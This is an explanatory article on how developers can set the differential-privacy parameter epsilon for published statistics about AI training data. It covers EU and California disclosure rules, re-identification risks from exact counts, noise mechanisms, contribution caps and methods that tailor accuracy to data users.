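# Choosing how much noise to add to published statistics about AI training data

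## What do developers publish about training data, and how can it expose someone?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what the figures reveal about any one of them. A publisher who follows it adds random noise to each figure before release. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the amount of noise. A smaller ε means more noise, which strengthens privacy but makes the figures less accurate. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the standard in 2006. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn among the users of the standard, along with the US government, which applied it to the 2020 census.

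The mathematics doesn't determine ε, so someone has to choose it. AI developers face this choice because they compute public figures from training and test data that can contain private messages, medical records and other information about people who never expected to be included in a statistic. One way to choose would be to ask readers of the figures how much error they can tolerate, ask the people in the data how much risk they accept, and see whether any ε satisfies both. How much the choice matters depends on what developers publish, since some of their figures are so coarse that noise would add little protection.

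### What developers release

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models (models with many possible uses, such as those behind chatbots) to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI has filed one for GPT-5.5, according to Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these filings. Developers also publish dataset documentation, often voluntarily. For example, the web page for a collection of voice recordings might break down the speakers by age, language and medical condition. Companies that run chatbots publish statistics on user conversations, such as OpenAI's Signals data. Nearly every developer also publishes evaluation aggregates, which are summary test results such as a model's accuracy on a set of patient records.

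How much a published figure can expose someone depends heavily on how many people it covers. A legally required summary may describe trillions of words, of which any one person contributed a tiny share. But a documentation page or a medical test set may describe only a few hundred people, few enough that a single person can visibly change the numbers.

### What the EU and California ask for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form on which providers tick one of three boxes to show the size of each type of data. Text is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

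| Type of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |
| Video | under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | over 1 million hours |

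The middle range for text spans a factor of ten thousand. Each answer covers all sources together, and the provider need not break it down by source. The provider may also leave out datasets that keep changing. For data from its own users, the provider states on the form whether it trained on conversations with its models and whether it trained on data from its other products, then gives a general description of the products and the types of data. It does not have to report the number of users or messages.

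Two parts of the form require more exact answers. Providers must name every large public dataset they used, where "large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type. They must also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped, or, for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A prolific blogger whose web address is her own name could appear on that list. Adding noise would be a poor remedy, because it would mean omitting some domains the developer scraped and including others it didn't, and the copyright holders who need the list could no longer rely on it.

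California's rules are looser about size. The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), usually called AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets before they offer a system to Californians. The summary must include the number of data points, but this "may be in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that change. The statute does not set the ranges, so developers choose how wide to make them. Developers only have to disclose whether the datasets include personal information. The statute defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning by the developer, so a set of patient records that a developer used only for testing falls under the same duty as a crawl of the web.

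A developer can often meet such requirements without adding noise. Suppose one heavy user contributed a million tokens to a corpus of about 10 trillion. Deleting all her text would shrink the total by one part in ten million, and the developer would tick a different box only if the total were within a million tokens of a boundary.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the Californian law in court. Its two main claims, according to *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), are that the Fifth Amendment bars the state from making it give up its trade secrets, and that the First Amendment bars the state from forcing it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block enforcement while the case continues. He criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry in his order,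 as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

xAI appealed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, recounts. That appeal concerns only temporary relief. The constitutional claims are still undecided, and developers must go on publishing in the meantime. The dispute is about trade secrets and speech, and the privacy of the people in the data plays little part in it. But one question from the bench bears on them indirectly. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If it extends well beyond general ranges, a later law could require exactly the sort of fine-grained counts that put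 individuals at risk.

Developers are already under pressure to publish more detail. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found and scored 80 of the European summaries, and their *GPAI Training Transparency* criticizes vague and incomplete information. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance "broad and vague at best" and gives OpenAI's Californian disclosure as an example. The disclosure names broad sources such as public websites, licensed datasets and user data, so readers cannot judge how the data might affect particular groups. These complaints are fair, but answering them with more detailed figures, especially breakdowns by group, would remove much of the protection that coarse ranges already provide.

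### How an exact count gives someone away

Suppose a dataset page reports 1,204 contributors with a given diagnosis. A contributor named Ana asks the developer to delete her data and mentions the request on a public forum. The developer deletes it and updates the count to 1,203. Neither version of the page names anyone or is enough to identify Ana's diagnosis by itself, but anyone who saved the old version can compare the counts and work out that she has it. If the count had stayed at 1,204, the same reader would have learned that she does not.

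The inference holds only if nobody else with the diagnosis joined or left between the two versions. In a dataset that changes often, several people might have, so the difference alone can't confirm the inference. But an attacker who knows about the other changes can subtract them, and one who can run many queries on the data has even more information.

Pairs of pages like these are easy to find. The European form has a field for links to earlier versions of a summary, and a provider that keeps training its model on new data must normally update the summary every six months. Successive versions will mostly look alike, because the form offers only three broad size ranges for each type of data. The danger is that a developer trying to be helpful could easily enter an exact count in the optional fields, where the European Commission invites details such as the sizes of individual datasets, or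 in the line for demographic characteristics of the training data.

Older methods of protection do not solve this. The simplest is to remove names, as Massachusetts did in the mid-1990s when it released health records of state employees. Fioretto and colleagues describe how Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and compared it with the health data. Six people in the city shared the governor's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his zip code. This let Sweeney identify the governor's medical records, which she sent to him.

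A later method, k-anonymity, replaces exact details with ranges until at least k people look the same. Fioretto and colleagues use an invented example to show how it can fail. A woman named Marcia appears in a table of state employees and in a table of a credit company's customers. In each table, four people share her age range and the first digits of her zip code. The credit scores of the four employees are 650, 590, 597 and 613, and those of the four customers are 815, 613, 376 and 727. Only 613 occurs in both, so an attacker who knows that Marcia is in both tables can work out her score. The ranges obscured her age and address, but the exact scores still allowed the attacker to match her records. A summary that reports size in ranges but adds one exact figure has the same weakness.

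Fioretto and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a method cannot protect people across repeated releases if it is both perfectly accurate and deterministic (always giving the same output for the same data), so some randomness is necessary.

### What differential privacy promises

The definition starts from a comparison. Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing one unit of data turns one into the other. The contributors with the diagnosis before Ana's deletion and those after it form such a pair. A randomised procedure M, which takes in a dataset and puts out a result for publication, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

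P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, the inequality means that no result or group of results can be more than e^ε times as likely with Ana's data as without it. The same limit applies in the other direction, because the inequality holds for every pair of datasets in either order. At ε = 0.06, the factor is about 1.06. If the page has a 60% chance of showing a figure of 1,200 or more with Ana's data, it must have at least a 56.5% chance without it.

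The exact count fails this test at any ε. The page shows 1,204 with probability one if Ana is included and probability zero if she isn't, and no finite factor can turn zero into one. A range also fails. If one box ended at 1,203 and the next began at 1,204, removing Ana would move the tick from one box to the other. Coarse ranges therefore carry no formal guarantee, but they protect people in practice because an attacker seldom finds a total right at a boundary.

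Delta (δ) is the amount by which the bound may be exceeded. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published the entire raw file with probability δ, and nothing otherwise, would satisfy the definition. The Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise with scale Δ/ε to a statistic, has a δ of zero.

The Δ in that expression is the sensitivity, the most that one unit of data can change the statistic. If the unit is a person, a count of people with a diagnosis has a sensitivity of 1. A count of messages about the diagnosis has no such limit, since one person may have written thousands. The developer would first have to cap each person's contribution. With a cap of, say, 20 messages, the sensitivity is 20, and the count needs 20 times as much noise as the count of people at the same ε.

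Developers choose what counts as one unit, such as a message, a document or everything from one person. This unit of privacy is easy to overlook in a published claim, and it can matter more than ε. When δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for each message weakens to at most 50ε for someone who wrote 50 messages.

Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee on a protected result, as long as it does not use the raw data. The developer can round the noisy count or replace a negative value with zero, and an outsider can compare it with a voter roll, an old web page or a leaked database that nobody knew about at the time, without raising ε. Removing names from the Massachusetts records gave no such guarantee, and comparing them with a voter roll was enough to identify someone.

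Privacy loss adds up across repeated releases from the same data. If the developer had published both versions of the diagnosis page with fresh noise at the same ε, the 1,203 people in both counts would have a combined privacy loss of up to 2ε. Ana's loss would stay at ε, because the second page doesn't depend on her data.

### What ε means for an attacker

A factor of e^ε is hard to picture, but Bayes' rule turns it into something more familiar. Imagine an attacker who knows everything about the other contributors and gives even odds, 50%, that Ana is among those with the diagnosis. After seeing the published figure, the attacker multiplies these odds by the ratio of two probabilities: that of the figure if she is in the count, and that of the same figure if she is not. With δ at zero, the definition caps the ratio at e^ε. The odds can therefore rise from 1 to 1 to at most e^ε to 1, which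 corresponds to a certainty of

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The same reasoning works from any starting point. The last column below assumes an attacker who begins with a 1% suspicion.

| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Highest certainty from 50% | Highest certainty from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.06 | 51.5% | 1.06% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 403 | 99.75% | 80% |

At ε = 0.06, the attacker learns almost nothing. At ε = 6, the guarantee still holds, but an attacker who starts from even odds could become nearly certain, and one who starts with a faint suspicion could come to hold a strong one. The limit also depends on whether ε covers a single message or everything a person wrote. With ε = 0.1 per message, an attacker starting from even odds can reach at most 52.5% confidence about any one message, but up to 99.3% about a person with 50 messages.

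These ceilings describe the worst case, which can happen often. With Laplace noise, this well-informed attacker reaches the ceiling whenever the published value is 1,204 or more, which happens half the time if Ana has the diagnosis. An attacker who has to guess about the other 1,203 people will usually learn less, but the developer can't know how much outsiders have already found out.

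## How much error does a given epsilon cause?

With the Laplace mechanism, a short formula links ε to the size of the error. A publisher can use it to estimate a figure's likely error at a chosen ε, or to find the smallest ε that keeps the error within a limit. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith, 2006) introduced both the mechanism and differential privacy, the latter under the name ε-indistinguishability.

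### How the noise works

The publisher computes the true statistic, draws a random number from a Laplace distribution and publishes the sum of the two. The distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, so small errors are common, large ones are rare, and the figure is as likely to be too high as too low. Its density at a value x is

(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b),

where the scale b sets how widely the noise spreads. The mechanism uses b = Δ/ε.

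A few lines show why this scale gives ε-differential privacy. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, whose true statistics are f(D) and f(D′), and any published value r. The noise has to cover the distance between the true statistic and r, so the densities at r under the two datasets have the ratio

e^(−|r − f(D)|/b) / e^(−|r − f(D′)|/b) = e^((|r − f(D′)| − |r − f(D)|)/b).

The two distances in the exponent cannot differ by more than the distance between f(D) and f(D′), which is at most Δ. The ratio is therefore at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε when b = Δ/ε. The bound holds at every r, so it also holds for any set of results, and δ is zero.

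The noise needed at a given ε does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a count of 1,204 needs the same noise as a count of 12 million. An error of 50 is about 4% of the first count but negligible in the second, so in practice the noise mainly affects the accuracy of figures about small groups.

### From an error limit to ε

Adding up the density beyond a distance α on both sides gives the probability of an error at least that large:

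P(|error| ≥ α) = e^(−αε/Δ).

If data users can accept such an error with probability β, the publisher sets the right-hand side equal to β and solves for ε:

ε = Δ ln(1/β) / α.

Suppose the dataset page reports that 1,204 contributors share a diagnosis, and researchers use that count to decide whether the dataset is large enough for a study. An error of up to 50 would not change their decision, and they can accept a larger error 5% of the time. Adding or removing one person changes the count by 1, so ε = ln(20)/50, or about 0.06.

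At that ε, the median size of the error is Δ ln(2)/ε, or about 12 people. The average size is Δ/ε, about 17, and the standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, about 24. (The 2006 paper loosely gives the standard deviation as Δ/ε, but *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) correctly gives the variance as 2Δ²/ε².) The chance of an error of at least a given size falls by a factor of 20 for every 50 people added to that size, so an error of 100 or more occurs about once in 400 releases.

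The formula also shows which requirements raise ε most. Halving the permitted error to 25 doubles ε to 0.12. Keeping the error at 50 but asking for 99% certainty instead of 95% raises ε only to 0.09, because β enters the formula through a logarithm. An ε of about 0.0008 would make the average error as large as the count itself. At a much smaller ε, no other method of adding noise would make the figure useful, because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, once ε is far below one divided by the number of people in the dataset, even replacing everybody's data would barely change the published result.

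The same steps work for other statistics once the publisher knows the sensitivity. Fioretto and colleagues use the example of the average age of 10,000 people aged 0 to 100. One person can change the average by at most 0.01 years, so at ε = 0.5 the error stays within about 0.06 years with 95% probability.

Some data users think of error as a percentage, so Naldi and D'Acquisto (2015), in *Differential Privacy*, rewrite the formula in those terms. If the true count is 100 and the published count must be within 20% of it with 80% probability, the formula gives an ε of 0.08. A larger count would need a smaller ε for the same percentage. But this version of the formula uses the true count, which the publisher is trying to keep confidential, so an ε computed from it can reveal information about that count.

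### Twenty counts instead of one

Now suppose the page lists 20 diagnoses, and the researchers again want a 95% probability, this time that all 20 counts are within 50 of their true values. A contributor could have all 20 diagnoses. Removing that person would lower every count by 1, so the sensitivity of the whole list is 20.

Each count must also have a smaller chance of missing, because any of the 20 could miss. If each one misses with a probability of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%. The formula then gives ε = 20 × ln(400)/50, or about 2.4, which is 40 times the ε for a single count. The higher sensitivity accounts for a factor of 20, and the smaller chance of missing accounts for a factor of 2.

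Counts for twenty age bands need a much smaller ε, because each contributor belongs to only one band. Removing a person changes a single count by 1, so the sensitivity stays at 1 and ε = ln(400)/50, about 0.12. This was one of the 2006 paper's improvements over earlier methods, which added noise to such tables in proportion to the number of categories.

Dwork and colleagues put the sensitivity of a table like this at 2 because they define neighbours differently. They replace one person's record with another's, so one category can lose a person while another gains one. Noise that gives an ε of 0.12 here would give an ε of 0.24 under their definition. Comparing the ε of two publishers therefore requires checking which definition each uses.

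### When one person has many documents

AI developers often count documents instead of people. If one contributor can supply up to 100 documents, the count's sensitivity is 100, and keeping the noise within 50 requires an ε of 6.

| Published figures, with noise within 50 at 95% probability | Sensitivity | ε needed | Highest certainty for an attacker starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count of people | 1 | 0.06 | 51.5% |
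| 20 categories that do not overlap | 1 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 20 counts that may overlap | 20 | 2.4 | 92% |
| One count of documents, up to 100 per person | 100 | 6 | 99.75% |

All four rows meet the same error limit, but the protection ranges from nearly complete to nearly none. If data users only need the number of contributors, the developer can publish that and get the protection in the first row. Otherwise, it can cap each person's contribution. A cap of 10 documents lowers the required ε to 0.6.

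The system for very large datasets described in *Plume* (2022) caps the number of categories in which one person can appear. If someone exceeds the cap, the system randomly picks the permitted number of categories and discards that person's records in the rest. According to the paper, the research literature typically assumes that the data already meets the cap.

Software that doesn't limit how much each person contributes to a statistic can look better than it is. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* compares several query systems, two of which, PINQ and Flex, cannot enforce such limits for people with several records. In one test, both had errors far below what the privacy guarantee requires because they had added too little noise.

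Capping each person's contribution is even harder when records belong to several people, such as messages in a group chat. Discarding a message because one participant is over the cap also removes it from everyone else's total. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) treats each record as a link between all its participants and tries to keep as many records as possible without letting anyone exceed the cap.

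### What a cap does to the count

A cap reduces the noise, but it also makes the count too low. If 20 contributors have 100 documents each and nobody else has more than 10, a cap of 10 discards 90 documents from each of the 20, so the count is 1,800 too low before the developer adds any noise. Statisticians call an error that is always in the same direction a bias. *Bounding User Contributions* (Amin, Kulesza and colleagues, 2019) began the study of how to balance this bias against the noise.

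Raising the cap by one document increases the average size of the noise by 1/ε and restores one document for each person above the cap. At ε = 0.06, 1/ε is about 17, so raising the cap is worthwhile as long as at least 17 people exceed it. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (Liu, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. For d categories, the publisher sets the cap at the size of the k-th largest contribution, where k is d/ε rounded up. The expected total error is then at most twice what the best possible cap would give. Finding that contribution means looking at private data, so the search also uses some of the privacy budget, though a very small amount was enough in the paper's experiments.

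The rule gives a good cap for a given ε, but the error may still be far above the limit. In the example, the researchers wanted an error below 50, and the 17th largest contribution is 100 documents. At ε = 0.06, a cap of 100 produces noise that averages about 1,700, while a cap of 10 produces a bias of 1,800.

*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that the largest values in a real dataset, and even the mean, are usually far above the median, possibly by orders of magnitude. A low cap then cuts off what may be the most interesting data, while a high cap means that a handful of people determine how much noise is added for everybody. If in doubt, a publisher of averages should probably lean towards the higher cap. The thesis finds that, for evenly spread values, the error from cutting off too much grows with the square of the shortfall, while the noise grows only in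 proportion to the cap. I would be more hesitant to choose the higher cap for a dataset in which one person wrote 10,000 documents.

 Covering that one person would make the noise a hundred times larger than a cap of 100 does.

### What accuracy calculators leave out

Software can convert between ε and error automatically. OpenDP, an open-source library for differential privacy, has functions that convert a noise scale into an error limit and back. These limits cover only error from the noise. OpenDP's *Assessing Utility* warns that the library does not compensate for bias from clipping, which forces values into a fixed range, as a cap does.

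The omission matters even when the bias is small. Suppose the cap is 10 documents per contributor and only one contributor exceeds it, with 40, so the count loses 30 documents. A calculator would still report an error within 50 with 95% probability, but the published figure would fall within 50 of the true count only about 85% of the time.

OpenDP's *Accuracy* demonstrates a similar failure with the ages of 1,000 Californians. An analyst asks for the average age at ε = 1, with a 95% interval. When the analyst enters the correct number of people, the interval extends 0.30 years either side of the estimate and contains the true average in 94 of 100 trials. When the analyst wrongly enters 1,050, the software adds 50 invented people aged 50. The interval shrinks to 0.29 years either side, because each person seems to have less influence on the average, but it contains the true average in only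 68 of 100 trials. The software calculated the interval correctly for the average of the padded data, not the average of the real data. Neither interval covers sampling error, the difference between these 1,000 people and the population they came from.

A better algorithm cannot remove the bias in general. Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2023), in *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, prove a limit for estimating an average from n independent values. If all that the publisher knows is that the variance is at most 1, and δ is small enough, the mean squared error is at least of the order of

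1/n + B² + 1/(n²ε²B²),

where B is the largest bias the method allows. The first term is ordinary sampling error, the second comes from the bias itself, and the third is the cost of privacy. Halving B makes the third term four times as large.

The publisher has no need to clip if every value lies in a known, narrow range, as in a count of people, where each person adds either 0 or 1. Kamath and colleagues also construct an unbiased method for symmetric distributions, but it requires a δ above zero. Documents per person rarely follow a symmetric distribution, because the heavy contributors are all on one side. A data user can average out noise by combining several estimates, but a cap that makes one month's count too low will usually make the next month's too low as well.

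### Laplace or Gaussian noise

For long lists of overlapping counts, a publisher can reduce error by using Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, instead of Laplace noise. The amount of Laplace noise depends on the sum of the changes one person can cause, which is 20 for someone who appears in 20 counts. The amount of Gaussian noise depends on the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √20, or about 4.5. To use Gaussian noise, the publisher has to accept a δ above zero.

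Fioretto and colleagues give the exact condition, which Balle and Wang derived in 2018. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ,

where Δ₂ is the square-root measure of sensitivity and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Applying this condition to the running example, with δ at one in a million, gives the last column below.

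| Overlapping counts, all within 50 at 95% probability | ε with Laplace noise (δ = 0) | ε with Gaussian noise (δ = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 15 | 3.3 |

Laplace noise is better when one person can affect only a few counts, Laplace and Gaussian noise break even at about five, and Gaussian noise is much better beyond that. The length of the list alone therefore does not settle the choice. Each person falls into only one of the 20 age bands, for example, so Laplace noise is better there, needing an ε of 0.12 compared with about 0.23 for Gaussian noise.

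The table does not account for the stronger guarantee of Laplace noise, which has a δ of zero. *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* (2020) compares Laplace and Gaussian noise with the same variance and the same δ of one in a million. It finds the same pattern as the table, with Laplace noise giving more privacy when a person affects few counts and Gaussian noise giving more when a person affects many.

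Gaussian noise has to grow as δ shrinks, so a smaller δ favors Laplace noise. *Count on Your Elders* (2024) finds that, for a running total updated over T time steps, the best Laplace method has a lower error bound than Gaussian noise once δ is below the order of T^(−0.92). For a year of daily updates, that threshold is about 0.4%, ignoring a constant factor, and publishers normally insist on a far smaller δ.

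### Is one kind of noise best for every reader?

For a single count, a publisher can choose the best noise without knowing which kinds of error matter to data users. One user may care about the average error, another only about whether the count is exactly right.

Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, study geometric noise, a version of Laplace noise that takes only whole numbers. The probability of adding z is

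(1 − e^(−ε)) / (1 + e^(−ε)) × e^(−ε|z|).

In their model, each data user has prior beliefs about the count and assigns a loss to each possible error. The loss can take any form, as long as it never decreases as the error grows. They prove that every such user can do as well with geometric noise as with noise designed for that user alone at the same ε. The comparison covers all methods whose output depends on the data only through the true count.

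The result relies on users interpreting the published figure using what they already believe. For example, a user might be sure that either all or none of the 101 people in a dataset have some property, consider the two equally likely, and only want to know which is true. At ε = 0.06, the published count differs from the true one 97% of the time, so reading it literally is almost useless. If the user instead treats any figure of 51 or more as 101 and anything lower as 0, the answer is wrong only 2.4% of the time. This reinterpretation uses only the already noisy figure, so it does not weaken anyone's privacy.

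*Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (Gupte and Sundararajan, 2010) extended the result to cautious users, who assign no probabilities to the possible counts and want to minimize their worst-case expected loss. For a single count, the publisher can therefore choose the shape of the noise without consulting users. The publisher still has to choose ε, which both results take as given.

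*Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* (Brenner and Nissim, 2010) proves that no single way of adding noise is best for every user of a table of categories, of two or more counts together, or of a sum to which one person can add more than 1. For users with prior beliefs, the result depends on a diagram in which each possible answer is a point and a line joins any two answers that neighbouring datasets can produce. If the diagram contains a loop, no single way of adding noise is best for all of these users. The diagram for a single count has no loop, because it is a chain from 0 to 1 to 2 and so on.

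Loops appear once the statistic is slightly more complicated. If one person can contribute up to two documents, a change in that person's data can move the total from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or directly from 0 to 2, so those three answers form a triangle. The count of documents and the list of 20 diagnoses both have such loops. Laplace noise still protects the people in them, but noise that suits one reader may serve another poorly, so the publisher has to decide whose errors matter. Brenner and Nissim suggest looking for noise that is close to the best for nearly every reader.

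Even for one reader, other distributions can add less noise than Laplace. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* notes that a staircase-shaped distribution has the lowest variance at a given ε for a single statistic that can take any value, such as an average. *Mind the gap* (2026) looks for low-noise distributions when δ is above zero, for publishers who accept moderate or weak privacy and need to keep the expected noise low.

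## How can data users' error tolerances set the noise?

A published count usually has several kinds of reader, who rarely need the same accuracy. Suppose five data users want to know how many contributors to a dataset share a diagnosis. A hospital planning a trial can accept an error of 10 people, a statistician 25, a research team 50 and a journalist 200. A charity that only wants to know whether the number is in the tens of thousands can accept 1,000. Each can accept a larger error 5% of the time.

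All five state their limits as numbers of people, before anyone looks at the data. The publisher can therefore use the formula ε = Δ ln(1/β)/α to turn each limit into an ε that reveals nothing about the count, unlike an ε computed from a percentage limit.

| Largest acceptable error, at 95% | ε needed | Average size of the noise | Highest certainty for an attacker starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
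| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 57% |
| 25 | 0.12 | 8 | 53% |
| 50 | 0.06 | 17 | 51.5% |
| 200 | 0.015 | 67 | 50.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 334 | 50.1% |

If the publisher answers each user separately with fresh noise, the privacy losses add up to 0.50. Someone who collects all five answers could go from even odds to 62% confidence about a contributor such as Ana. A single figure at ε = 0.30 meets every user's tolerance with less privacy loss, because an error within 10 is also within 25, 50, 200 and 1,000.

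The hospital's limit therefore determines how much privacy everyone in the dataset gives up. Without the hospital, an ε of 0.12 would be enough, so the publisher has good reason to ask whether the trial needs a count accurate to within 10 rather than 25.

### Giving each user only the accuracy they need

Everyone sees the same figure on a public web page. A publisher who answers users individually can protect people better by giving the charity a rougher figure than the hospital. But if the users share their answers and each answer contains independent noise, averaging them cancels some of the noise, and the combined loss is the full 0.50.

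The publisher can avoid this by building each noisier answer from a more accurate one. *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* illustrates this with a flu report that has an accurate version for government executives and a noisier one for the internet. The publisher uses the data only once, to produce the most accurate figure. It then adds more randomness to that figure to make the next most accurate one, and repeats this for each remaining version.

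Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy*, give an exact recipe for Laplace noise. To turn a figure with privacy level ε₂ into a rougher one with a smaller ε₁, the publisher

- keeps the figure unchanged with probability (ε₁/ε₂)², and
- otherwise adds new Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε₁.

The rougher figure then has exactly the noise that the Laplace mechanism would have given it at ε₁. Adding the variances is a quick check. The first figure has a variance of 2Δ²/ε₂². With probability 1 − (ε₁/ε₂)², the second step adds noise with variance 2Δ²/ε₁², which raises the overall variance by 2Δ²/ε₁² − 2Δ²/ε₂². The sum is 2Δ²/ε₁², the variance of the Laplace mechanism at ε₁.

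In the example, the statistician receives the hospital's figure unchanged 16% of the time, and otherwise receives it with extra noise that averages 8 people. The research team receives the statistician's figure unchanged 25% of the time. The chance of receiving an unchanged figure is about 6% for the journalist and about 4% for the charity.

Suppose the hospital receives 1,207. The other four answers depend only on that number and on random draws independent of the data. Someone who holds all five answers therefore knows no more about Ana than the hospital does, and the total privacy loss (ε) is 0.30. If a smaller group pools its answers, the loss is only that of its most accurate answer, so ε is 0.015 for the journalist and the charity together.

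The same method lets a publisher release a rough figure first and a more accurate one later. Koufogiannis and colleagues have the publisher draw the noise for all privacy levels at once and keep the more accurate figures secret until someone needs them. A developer could publish the count at ε = 0.06 and release the hospital's figure a year later, for a total ε of 0.30. If the second release used fresh noise, it would have only 0.24 left, and its error limit would be 12.5 instead of 10. This works only while the data stay the same. If Ana deletes her records in the meantime, the stored figure will still be based on data that included them.

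The method also can't prevent leaks. If the hospital posts its figure online, everyone can see a count with an ε of 0.30, including the people who were supposed to receive rougher versions. The guarantee still holds at 0.30, but the rougher answers no longer provide extra protection.

### What happens if the publisher checks accuracy against the true answer?

Islam, Rehmani and Chen (2022), in *An Optimized Privacy-Utility Trade-off Framework for Differentially Private Data Sharing*, propose a system in which users state their needs and software searches for a suitable ε. It has three main settings:

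- *Required accuracy.* Each user names a figure such as 95%, meaning a relative error of 5%.
- *Tolerance coefficient.* The actual accuracy may differ from the required accuracy by at most this much, in either direction. The experiments use 2 percentage points.
- *Minimum number of satisfied users.* If too few users get an acceptable answer, the software starts from a higher ε next time and searches in smaller steps.

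For each query, the software begins with a default ε, draws 1,000 noise values and computes the average accuracy they would give. If the accuracy is within the user's tolerance, the user gets a noisy answer. If it is too low, the software skips the query, and the user has to negotiate, for example by paying for a more accurate answer. If it is too high, the software lowers ε in small steps until the accuracy comes within range. Only the final ε counts against the privacy budget.

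Islam and colleagues tested the system on a public dataset of about 32,000 adults. Ten simulated users each asked one query and required an accuracy between 93% and 99%. The table gives the total ε for all ten queries when the default is 0.5.

| Type of query | Same ε for every query | Same ε, but repeated queries reuse old answers | ε found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.12 |
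| Average | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.01 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.03 |

With steps of 0.0005, all ten users got acceptable answers in nearly every test. The exceptions were counts, where a default ε of 0.1 satisfied six users and a default of 0.2 satisfied eight. With steps of 0.05, only four of the ten users who asked for averages were satisfied at every default ε. A large step can jump from an answer that is too accurate to one that is not accurate enough.

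The savings look substantial, but they depend on a search that compares the noisy answers with the true one. For a count, the average error is 1/ε people, so the average accuracy is 1 − 1/(ε × count). The ε at which the search stops therefore depends on the count, and a user can work backwards from that ε to the count.

If a user requires 93% accuracy with a tolerance of 2 points, the search lowers ε until the average accuracy falls to 95%, which happens when 1/(ε × count) is 0.05. For a count of 1,204, that is an ε of about 0.0166. Anyone who knows the settings can divide 20 by ε to estimate the count. This estimate would typically miss by about 30 people, because the software averages over random draws and lowers ε in steps. The noisy answer misses by about 60 on average, so ε reveals more about the count than the answer does.

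The system records ε on a blockchain ledger so that the people in the data can verify how much of the budget each query used. Data users, the third parties that the paper treats as a serious threat to privacy, can read the ledger too. With a default ε of 0.5 and the same settings, even a skipped query suggests that the count is about 22 or lower.

So the ε on the ledger is not a valid bound on what a user learns from the ledger and the answer together. A correct account would also have to include the privacy loss from the search. The algorithm also sets the sensitivity to 1 for every type of query. That is right for counts of people, but removing the oldest person from a dataset could lower the maximum age by several years. With the correct sensitivity, maximums and minimums would need a higher ε, and some or all of the savings in the last two rows could disappear.

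With a limit in people, the search is unnecessary, because the publisher can work out ε without looking at the data.

### Setting a separate limit for each figure

Most pages contain more than one statistic, and users may care much more about some than others. Keeping 20 overlapping diagnosis counts within 50, with 95% probability for the whole list, takes an ε of about 2.4. Suppose the researchers need that accuracy for only two of the diagnoses and can accept an error of 500 for the other 18. The publisher can then use a different noise scale for each count and add up the losses:

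ε = 2 × ln(400)/50 + 18 × ln(400)/500 ≈ 0.46.

That is less than a fifth of the original ε, and all that the publisher had to do was ask which diagnoses mattered.

Users' error limits can also determine which figures need their own noise. Suppose a page gives counts for 20 non-overlapping age bands and their total. Users want each band to be within 200 of its true count and the total within 50, each with 95% probability. If the publisher added noise only to the bands and then summed them, the total would include the noise from all 20, and keeping it within 50 would take an ε of about 0.25. If the total had its own noise, it would need an ε of 0.06 and the bands would need 0.015, for a combined ε of 0.075.

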